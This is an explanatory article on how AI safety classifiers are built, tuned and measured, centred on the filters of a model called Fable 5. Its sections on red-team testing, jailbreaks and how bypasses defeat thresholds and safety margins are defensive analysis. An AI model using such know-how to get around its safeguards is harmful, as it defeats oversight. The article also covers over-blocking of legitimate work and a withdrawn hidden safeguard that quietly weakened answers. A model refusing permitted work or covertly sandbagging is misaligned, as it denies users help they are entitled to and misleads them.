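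The allowed list also contains harmful requests on other subjects, such as making counterfeit money. A classifier for chemical weapons should leave these to other safeguards. The allowed list needs as much care as the forbidden one, because the classifier learns from it where the forbidden subject ends. The researchers found that refining the allowed list reduced false positives.

Next, the researchers use a language model to write training examples. They choose one trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, because refusals would leave gaps in the data. It writes requests in every category on the list, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases the examples and combines them with known ways of bypassing safeguards, and a model also invents new attacks. The researchers then add harmless text collected from contractors.

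This method lets a developer respond quickly to a new threat or complaint by rewriting a rule, generating new examples and retraining the classifier without waiting for real attacks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter in August. The weakness is that a model generates the examples, and actual patients and programmers may phrase their requests quite differently. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training data more representative of real traffic could improve the classifiers.

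The third step is training. The researchers take a small language model and train it to predict whether each example is harmful. The classifier that checks answers has the harder task, because it sees only the beginning of an answer and must predict whether the whole answer will be harmful. Its training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over every position of (error in predicting the label from the text so far)

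The first term keeps the classifier good at modelling ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of this term. The second penalises a wrong prediction at each point in the answer. During training, the researchers gradually replace the score at each position with the highest score up to that point. This matches how people use the filter, since a system can't reverse its decision to cut off an answer.

A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the score for those words towards 50%, even though they are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the positions where the classifier is most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop a harmless answer.

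Finally, the developer sets the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongly blocked requests. For example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On single questions from the same collection, the limit was 5%.

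These choices greatly affect how a filter performs. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the researchers' first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it commercially unusable. An improved version, built to block questions about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked about 95% of attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone.

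The 0.38 figure is fairly rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also depends on which subjects the filter covers. With the prototype's broader list of forbidden content, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai, more than four times as high.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so a filter that applies the same checks to everything uses most of its computing power on harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set out to reduce the computing power required, but their first change increased it. They replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmful only when read with the question that prompted them. The new classifier used 50% more computing power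 than the older design, and testers found serious weaknesses about half as often.

They then put a smaller classifier in front, which uses about a third as much compute as the stronger one. It checks every exchange and passes about 10% on to the stronger one. If the stronger check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

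The arrangement also keeps most of the lightweight classifier's false alarms from affecting users. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless requests. Used alone, it would block all 1,000, but if a stronger classifier checks them and wrongly stops 4, only those 4 go unanswered. The developer can therefore set the lightweight classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious, which makes it less likely to miss an attack.

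In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers the main model already produces as it processes text, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

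| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The researchers measured the last refusal rate in shadow mode, running the filter on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month and recording its decisions without acting on them.

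The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add less than 1%. The drop in refusals is more modest. The final system refused 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which makes the drop look larger. Adding a cheap classifier in front of a strong one left refusals almost unchanged, and the final system refuses slightly more than that pair. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

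The final system's advantage in security is based on a small number of discovered weaknesses. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. All of these filters also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of a filter on programming or health.

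### The threshold rule

A developer could work out where it should set the threshold with a short calculation if it knew how bad each kind of mistake was.

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of stopping a harmless request and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_miss. The filter should stop the request when letting it through would cost more:

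p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

p × (C_block + C_miss) > C_block

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If blocking something harmless is as bad as missing something harmful, the filter should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.01%.

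Suppose two in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind come from attackers, and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. Letting all 10,000 through does as much harm as 20,000 wrong blocks, while blocking them all causes only 9,998, so under the rule, the filter should block them all. A filter that blocks many harmless requests on a dangerous subject may be badly built, or its developer may have built it well and judged a miss to be very harmful.

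Under this rule, the threshold should also depend on other safeguards. Fallback reduces C_block because the user still gets an answer, which justifies a lower threshold and more blocking. Monitoring that catches attackers later reduces C_miss and justifies less blocking. If the same help is freely available elsewhere, a miss gives the attacker little, so C_miss is again lower and less blocking is justified. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and subject according to the model's capability, which fits this reasoning.

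### Why the rule is hard to apply

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score usually isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 1% of requests with a score of 1% are harmful. A classifier trained on synthetic examples is unlikely to be calibrated without correction, because harmful examples are far more common in its training data than in real traffic.

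Whether a filter should block a request depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the request's score. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on training data in which half the examples are harmful, a score of 90% means that harmful examples get that score nine times as often as harmless ones. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that a request with that score is harmful are 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should still block it. But if only one request in a million is harmful, the probability falls to about 0.0009%, and the filter should let the request through.

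That number is hard for a developer to measure. To count harmful requests, the developer would have to recognise them, and attackers try to look like ordinary customers. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of labelled data. If one in 10,000 requests at a given score is harmful, experts would have to examine about 100,000 of them to expect ten harmful ones. Attackers may change their methods once they learn what the filter stops, which would make the old figures unreliable.

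Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrate" differently, to mean adjusting a threshold until the filter refuses a chosen share of ordinary conversations, such as 0.1% of WildChat. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing true probabilities or specifying how much harm each kind of error does, although choosing 0.1% still involves an implicit judgement about that harm.

Nobody has reliable figures for the harm from each kind of error either. To estimate C_miss, the harm from a miss, a developer would need to know how likely an answer is to lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and how much damage the attack would do. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of a thousand. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong block, the threshold is about 0.1%, and if it is a million times as harmful, the threshold is about 0.0001%. Anthropic defended its broad biology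 filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, which supports a low threshold but doesn't determine how low it should be.

C_block varies as well. The programmer with the broken login page loses a few minutes if Opus finds the fault, but a security team that can't confirm a flaw may leave it open for an attacker. Some wrong blocks therefore cause the harm the filter is supposed to prevent.

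### Four categories of cyber use

A developer has to decide what counts as harmful before it can estimate the consequences of a filter's mistakes. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic described four categories that it trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
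| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols for research, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

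Anthropic puts some techniques that defenders regularly use in the prohibited category because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. Benign and prohibited requests can look similar. For instance, taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign while debugging it is prohibited, but in both cases a user pastes in malicious code and asks about it.

Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. A classifier works only from text, and an attacker can easily claim to be authorised. Vetting lowers p in the threshold rule, so it can make sense to allow a verified security tester's request even when the filter should block the same request from a stranger.

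When Anthropic published the list, it counted a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the same flaw, and high-risk otherwise. The reasoning is sound, because an attacker gains little from a flaw that any scanner can find. But the rule is difficult for a classifier to apply, because it would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

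### The safety margin

Anthropic set the boundary on the harmless side of the line between low-risk and high-risk requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The gap between that line and the boundary is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Most requests in the margin are low-risk dual use, but some are benign work such as debugging.

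The margin compensates for the classifier's errors. Some harmful requests score lower than they should, and a lower threshold catches more of them. With a more accurate classifier, the developer can narrow the margin without missing more attacks.

A wider margin also makes minor bypasses less useful. Suppose that harmful requests score about 0.9, borderline requests score about 0.4, and some bypass lowers every score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the harmful request drops to 0.6 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.2, it is still blocked. Only the borderline request, which drops to 0.1, gets through, and that request was probably harmless anyway. (The numbers are invented, and real bypasses don't lower every score by the same amount.)

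The margin does not help against a bypass that pushes even the most dangerous requests below the threshold. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass: minor ones, which mainly let through requests in the margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. At the end of June, it considered every reported bypass of Fable 5 minor.

A wide margin also creates a political problem. The more harmless behaviour a filter blocks, the more ways people have to show they can get around it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a bypass has unlocked anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work, yet the government imposed export controls in response to their report.

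Anthropic has since worked with its Glasswing partners to draft a proposed scale for grading bypasses, which could help with this problem. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have would normally get the lowest grade, no matter how easily others could repeat it.

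## What a false-positive rate measures

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. A session is a whole conversation or piece of work, and may contain one request or several hundred. Anthropic called this early data and did not say whose sessions it had counted. They presumably came from customers with early access, since the public had only just received the model. The early testers Anthropic named included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC. If most of the testers did similar work, the figure was probably too low for the public, who also ask about symptoms and biology homework.

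Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, got a higher figure. When it ran Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of practical work tasks.

Other testers reported much more blocking. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, put the share of refused tasks at about 35%. That figure is uncertain because the article's pass rates for the same test imply that Opus stepped in on only roughly 15% of tasks, unless the evaluators weighted the tasks in some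 other way. The pass rates were 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on those where Opus stepped in, and 22.0% overall.

All of these are fallback or refusal rates, not false-positive rates, so they include correct stops.

For ordinary traffic, the false-positive rate may be close to the share of sessions that fall back. Suppose attackers were behind 1% of all sessions, which would be a high share, and the filter caught them all. If 5% of sessions fell back, four-fifths of those would be harmless, and the false-positive rate per session would be about 4%. The figure would be lower under Anthropic's own definition, in which blocking a vaccine researcher's question counts as a correct stop.

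### The figures of 0.03% and 0.05%

Two much smaller percentages are easy to mistake for Fable 5's rate. One of them, 0.05%, is the share of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' final experimental system would have refused in shadow mode. That system was a weapons filter on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Fable 5's filters are much broader.

The 0.03% figure concerns only one of Fable 5's safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. When people used Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them, the safeguard would make its answers less useful without telling them, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,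 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company also warned that users might see more false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, now describes a classifier that sends these requests to an Opus model, but the revised passage gives no percentage. The 0.03% was therefore a forecast for a safeguard that Anthropic replaced within days. The visible version probably fires more often. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly.

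Even for the hidden version, the 0.03% figure measured how often the safeguard fired, not how often it was wrong, as mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. The essay also argues that users can't detect a false positive from a hidden safeguard, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor answer. The developer therefore loses the complaints that would help it estimate how often the safeguard is wrong.

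In the system card, Anthropic also reports very low rates of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless prompts. A reader could confuse these with the filters' error rate, but they cover subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, not the biology and cybersecurity questions that the new filters stop.

| Share | Unit | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions | Early use of Fable 5 | Anthropic |
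| About 8% | Tasks | Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
| 9% | Questions | Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis |
| 2% | Tasks | GDPval-AA, practical work | Artificial Analysis |
| Nearly 100% | Questions | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| About 0.03% | Traffic | Forecast for the hidden safeguard on AI development | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
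| 0.05% | Requests | Experimental weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |

### Repetition

A filter checks every request, so someone who makes many requests runs the risk of a false stop many times. Let f be the false-positive rate per request and n the number of harmless requests in a session. One request passes with probability 1 − f. If the stops are independent of each other, all n requests pass with probability (1 − f)^n, which gives:

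chance of at least one false stop = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter wrongly stops one harmless request in a thousand. A session of 50 requests then has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of at least one false stop. An AI agent works through a task in many steps without waiting for the user, and the filter may check 1,000 steps in a single run, which raises the chance to 63%. If the agent uses the programming interface and its developer has not set up fallback, one stop can halt the whole task.

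To cut the risk for the 1,000-step run to 5%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per request, or one false stop in roughly 20,000 requests. Measuring a rate that low takes a great many test cases.

By the same formula, a per-session figure reveals little about the filter, because two filters with the same figure can differ by a factor of about a thousand in how often they wrongly stop a request. Suppose that exactly 5% of sessions include a stop and that all the stops are false. If every session has one request, the filter wrongly stops 5% of requests. With 50 requests per session, it wrongly stops about 0.1%, and with 1,000, about 0.005%.

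Sessions vary in length, and an average over sessions gives a short chat the same weight as a day of work. Suppose 90% of sessions have 5 requests and 10% have 500, and the filter wrongly stops 0.1% of requests in both. About 0.5% of the short sessions and 39% of the long ones would include at least one false stop. The average over all sessions is 4.4%, so the developer could truthfully advertise a rate below 5%, even though the long sessions contain more than 90% of all requests.

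Anthropic advertised Fable 5's lead over other models as largest on long and complex tasks, so the customers with the best reason to pay for it are likely to run the longest sessions. A false-positive rate averaged over all sessions understates how often the filter interrupts these customers.

Counting by user gives yet another number, which depends on how the false stops are distributed. Suppose every customer has 20 sessions a month and 5% of all sessions include a false stop. If the stops fall at random, 64% of customers (1 − 0.95^20) meet at least one in a month. If the same customers meet one in every session, only 5% of customers are affected, but they can hardly use the model.

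### Clustering

The second case is closer to how filters behave. A classifier looks for particular kinds of content, and people return to the same content day after day. A virologist asks about viruses all week, while an accountant may never mention one. Stops also cluster within a conversation or a software project, because the text that triggered the filter remains there.

The same false-positive rate can affect very different numbers of sessions, depending on how the false stops are distributed. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions with 50 harmless requests each, a filter that wrongly stops 0.1% of requests makes 500 false stops. If these occur independently, they affect about 490 sessions, nearly always once each. If they all occur in the 1% of sessions that deal with a sensitive subject, the filter wrongly stops 10% of the requests in those 100 sessions. Nearly all of those sessions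 then include a false stop, with an average of five per session, and the other 9,900 have none.

The false-positive rate per request is 0.1% whether or not false positives cluster, but clustering cuts the share of affected sessions from 4.9% to about 1%. By the same reasoning, the 63% risk for the agent's run is an overestimate for most agents and an underestimate for one that works on network security. With clustering, an agent working on the sensitive subject is practically certain to be stopped within 1,000 steps.

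Anthropic's forecast for the hidden safeguard implied that the affected requests would be heavily concentrated in a few organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers, sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all of the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. Organisations that develop language models probably send more traffic than most. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%, still a hundred times the rate for all traffic.

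Fallback further complicates the count because a conversation can stay on the weaker model, Opus, after a stop. A developer that counts the filter's decisions may record one stop even though the user received many answers from Opus.

Artificial Analysis counted the text that each model wrote when it tested Fable 5.1 in September, and found that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index. The filters had probably become less intrusive since June, when the figure for Fable 5 was 8%, but the two figures can't establish by how much because the June figure counted tasks rather than tokens. If Opus takes over halfway through a task, a count by task includes the whole task, while a count by tokens includes only the second half. The index had apparently changed too, since Fable 5 scored 64.9 on it in June and 62 in the September comparison.

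### Averaging

Suppose biology accounts for 3% of all sessions and 90% of those fall back. Biology then adds 2.7 percentage points (0.03 × 0.90) to the overall fallback rate. If the overall rate is 5%, the remaining 2.3 points come from the other 97% of sessions, where about 2.4% fall back. A lawyer would lose access to Fable 5 in about one session in forty, while a biologist would lose it in nine out of ten.

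These shares are invented, but 90% is plausible given how broad the biology filter was at launch. The rate across all sessions was still under 5% because most customers ask about other things. That average was accurate but almost useless to a biologist deciding whether to subscribe.

Averages also hide improvements. In August Anthropic updated the biology filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In the invented case, the same reduction would lower the fallback rate in biology from 90% to 13.5%, but the overall rate would fall only from 5% to 2.7%, and the lawyer would notice no difference.

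Even a rate for one field can be too coarse. After the update, Fable 5 answered many more questions about lab results and symptoms, but it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Suppose that a tenth of biology sessions are professional research of this kind, and that 90% of these fall back to the weaker model, compared with 5% of everyday biology sessions. The overall rate for biology would be 13.5%, with 9 of those points coming from professional research. That figure would greatly understate how often a virologist's sessions fall back and overstate how often a patient's do.

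Test results have the same weakness, since testers choose the mix of questions. The 8% in Artificial Analysis's index is an average over work tasks, which had few fallbacks, and science questions, which had many more. If the firm added another science test, the rate would rise without any change in the filter. Anthropic can also change the filter at any time, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that any score taken with the classifiers on may therefore become out of date.

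### Rarity

A filter with a very low false-positive rate can still be wrong almost every time it fires, if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones. The filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones:

correct stops = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false stops = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only 99 of about 10,100 stops, or 1%, are correct. This share is called the filter's precision, and it depends on how many requests are harmful as well as on the filter. If the same 10 million requests included 1,000 harmful ones, the same filter would make 990 correct stops and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision would be 9%.

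The filter can be useful despite its low precision. It reduces the number of harmful requests answered from 100 to one, while interrupting one harmless request in a thousand. Under the threshold rule, the filter is worth having if one missed attack does more harm than about 101 false stops (10,000 ÷ 99 ≈ 101). That condition is easy to meet for help with a biological weapon, but harder to meet for a minor security flaw that any free scanner would find.

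Because the filter's precision is low, a single stop is very weak evidence against the person who sent the request, who is harmless in 99 cases out of 100. Closing accounts on that basis would be unfair, and checking all 10,100 stops by hand would take reviewers more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

Repeated stops are weaker evidence of an attacker than they seem, because false stops cluster. A virologist may have ten harmless requests stopped in a morning. If the filter's mistakes were independent, and each user sent only harmful or only harmless requests, a second stop would raise the probability that the user is an attacker from 1% to about 91%. Because the mistakes cluster, a reviewer has to read the requests or know who the user is to tell the virologist from an attacker.

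The arithmetic also shows that a developer can't choose between two filters by their false-positive rates alone. Suppose an engineer could either halve the false-positive rate to 0.05% or raise the catch rate from 99% to 100%. The first change would let through about 5,000 more harmless requests, and the second would stop one more attack. Almost every user would prefer the first, but the second does more good if a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop.

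## What testing before release should include

Anthropic published much more about how hard Fable 5's filters were to bypass than about how often they stopped harmless requests. In the launch post, Anthropic described an internal test with an automated attacker, a bug bounty, work by outside teams and a trial of 30 public jailbreak techniques. On harmless requests, it gave one number, the share of sessions with a fallback, and said it aimed to reduce false positives after launch.

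### How Anthropic tested resistance to bypass

Most of the bypass tests used a set of attack tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic explains in the system card that it chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If a tester failed to get Fable 5 to complete a task, the cause was the safeguards and not a lack of skill in the model.

Anthropic built the automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task, could go back and try another route when it was blocked, and could split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.

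The 1,000 hours of bug bounty work are weaker evidence than they appear. Participants tested Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with nearly the same filters, rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. In a private competition on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded, but participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block.

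Professional testers got further. Within a few hours, the UK AISI found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5, working as an agent, to take several harmful steps in a row, but not reliably to complete a whole task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards, though it needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. Another tester, ALICE, completed none of the tasks but found that the filters blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, which suggests that small differences in wording could decide whether legitimate users got an answer.

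Anthropic's standard was that the safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also wrote that it had "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. There is a good argument for fixing bypasses first, since a developer can correct a false positive after launch but may be unable to undo the damage from a successful attack. That is a much weaker reason to leave false positives unmeasured, because counting them doesn't require skilled attackers and most of the material needed is already in ordinary traffic.

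### What the system cards report about harmless requests

The June system card includes a test of harmless requests. Anthropic asked the model sensitive but acceptable questions in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted how often it declined to engage. With its filters active, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of the questions through the programming interface. On claude.ai, where it also receives standing instructions from Anthropic (a system prompt), it declined 0.49%.

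These rates are weak evidence about the new filters, because the set probably contains few questions that those filters would stop. Anthropic's definition of a refusal also does not rule out counting a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 as a success.

The margin of error gives a rough idea of the size of the test. Anthropic reports the claude.ai rate as 0.49%, plus or minus 0.07 points. If this is a 95% confidence interval and the answers are independent, the number of answers is:

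n ≈ 1.96² × 0.0049 × 0.9951 ÷ 0.0007² ≈ 38,000

A test with about 38,000 answers, spread evenly over 16 areas and seven languages, has only about 340 for each combination of area and language. Even if the model refused none of the 340, its true refusal rate for that combination could be almost 0.9%. A large test can therefore provide little information about, for example, how often the model refuses questions on surveillance in Korean.

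Anthropic ran this kind of test on Opus 5 without the filters and, in the model's July card, reported refusal rates of 0.09% through the interface and 0.47% on claude.ai. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it reported rates of 0% and 0.34%, also without the filters. These results describe the models' trained refusals, so a customer can't use them to predict how often a filter will interrupt.

The July card also contains a more useful test. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code or responding to a break-in. It then compared how many of these sessions different models' filters would block. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, and they caught nearly as many requests in a separate set of harmful ones. When Anthropic repeated the comparison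 in September, Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer defensive sessions than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had given Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was more capable at cyberattacks.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were in use before Fable 5, so Anthropic had the material for such a test before the June launch. The launch post contains no such result.

### Public test sets

Researchers have been building sets of harmless but suspicious-looking requests for several years. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe questions, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions. A set of 250 is large enough to reveal a fault of that size, but a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal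 rate of about 1.2% on such questions.

OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is far larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. The researchers had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then used other models to remove any that were still harmful. They also made a harder set of about 1,000 prompts and added 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too. The method has the same weakness as synthetic training data, since language models both wrote the prompts and classified them as harmless.

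In 2025 Zhehao Zhang and colleagues published FalseReject, a dataset of 16,000 generated prompts in 44 categories, with a test set that people had checked. They tested 29 recent models and found that over-refusal persisted.

All three sets mainly test how a model answers single, short messages. A filter that checks files and tool output over hundreds of steps can fail in ways that no single question reveals. Developers may also train on a public set, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its scores.

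In 2026 evaluators also measured filters by running ordinary capability tests with the filters on. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, cites a drop from 42% to 5% in how often the filters triggered on one such test, FrontierBench. This method takes little extra work, because evaluators run the tests anyway. But the tasks are not drawn from customer use, and someone still has to check whether each block was a mistake.

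### A test plan

A developer could combine these methods before launch. Some parts of the plan below are documented practice, and others are recommendations that follow from how the filters work.

| Part | Standing | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on recent real traffic | Known practice | Mistakes on subjects nobody thought to test |
| Ordinary messages, including greetings | Recommendation | Blocks that background text triggers |
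| Harmless requests near the boundary, written by practitioners | Recommendation; researchers and language models have written similar sets | Blocks on the daily work of a whole profession |
| Long agent runs with alarming words in code, files and tool output | Partly known practice, through capability tests with filters on | Interruptions that build up over many steps |
| Several languages | Known practice for trained refusals, recommended for filters | Higher error rates outside English |
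| Each product surface | Partly known practice | Missing notices, empty answers and halted tasks |
| Early customers in the affected fields | Known practice for testing capability, recommended for filters | New uses that old traffic does not contain |
| The same harmful test set, run alongside | Known practice | A lower false-positive rate that lets more attacks through |

Shadow mode, in which the filter flags requests without blocking them, is the most efficient use of reviewers' time. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the developer can estimate the false-positive rate by reading only the flagged requests. Suppose a candidate filter flags 1,200 of a million requests, and reviewers read a random 300 of them and find 285 harmless. The filter would have wrongly stopped about 1,140 requests (0.95 × 1,200), a false-positive rate of about 0.11%. Sorting the flagged requests by subject also shows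 which fields the mistakes fall in.

Anthropic has used this method on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The early release of Mythos Preview to partners, who were vetted defenders, involved something similar. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in that model's system card, the classifiers could trigger on the partners' exchanges but did not block them. Nearly everything they flagged was presumably legitimate work, so the traffic is a good source of difficult cases, though it contains little of what the general public asks.

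Testing should include greetings, because stored memory, attached files or earlier messages can push even a harmless message over the filter's threshold. A tester could send "good morning" from an account whose memory describes the user as a toxicologist, and again from a software project that contains old security reports. Repeating the same few hundred short messages across many such backgrounds would show whether the filter flags harmless messages more often for people in certain professions.

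To test requests near the boundary, a developer could start with its own policy. In July Anthropic published a list of 14 kinds of cybersecurity work that it does not intend to block, including incident response, log analysis, malware reverse engineering, patch management and studying for certifications. Practitioners in each area could write requests based on their recent work, with the file attachments and shorthand they actually use. Soon after launch, CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had found Fable 5 passing routine incident-response tasks to Opus 4.8. Testing with practitioners' requests would probably have exposed this problem.

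Test requests about biology need their own writers, and not all of them should be researchers, because a pharmacist checking a drug interaction and a teacher preparing a lesson on viruses also use some of the same words as someone planning an attack. The writers could pair each harmless request with a similarly worded harmful one, as in XSTest, so that the developer can see whether the filter distinguishes between them or only reacts to the vocabulary.

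Long runs need a separate test because evidence of an attack builds up over many steps. Anthropic reports in the June card that the cyber safeguards for Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 attempts in an exploit-writing test, but only after 27 turns on average. A short test might have missed many of these blocks. One outside tester, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers detected an attack from the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared. This protects well against attackers, but an investigator who uploads the logs of a real break-in, or a programmer whose automated tests imitate one, also gives the filter every piece of an attack. The developer could give the model harmless tasks of these kinds and count how many runs finish without interruption.

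Once the test set exists, testers can easily check for differences between languages and product surfaces. In the June results, Fable 5 declined about 50 times as many harmless questions on claude.ai as through the bare interface. Testers should also record what the user sees after each block, since a fallback answer disrupts the user's work much less than a halted task does.

Early customers can try tasks that nobody else would think of. Stripe and IMC, two of Fable 5's early testers, are unlikely to ask much about toxins or malware. A hospital, a university laboratory and the security team of a medium-sized company would have tested the filters much harder. The developer should log every blocked request itself, because users do not report every problem and may switch to another model instead.

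A developer can reduce false positives to zero by turning the filter off, so whenever a filter improves on harmless requests, the developer should also test it on harmful ones. The harmful test set must also stay difficult. In September, Fable 5.1's filters fully saturated Anthropic's set. A developer can still use a saturated set to find a serious fault, but not to tell whether one good filter is slightly weaker than another.

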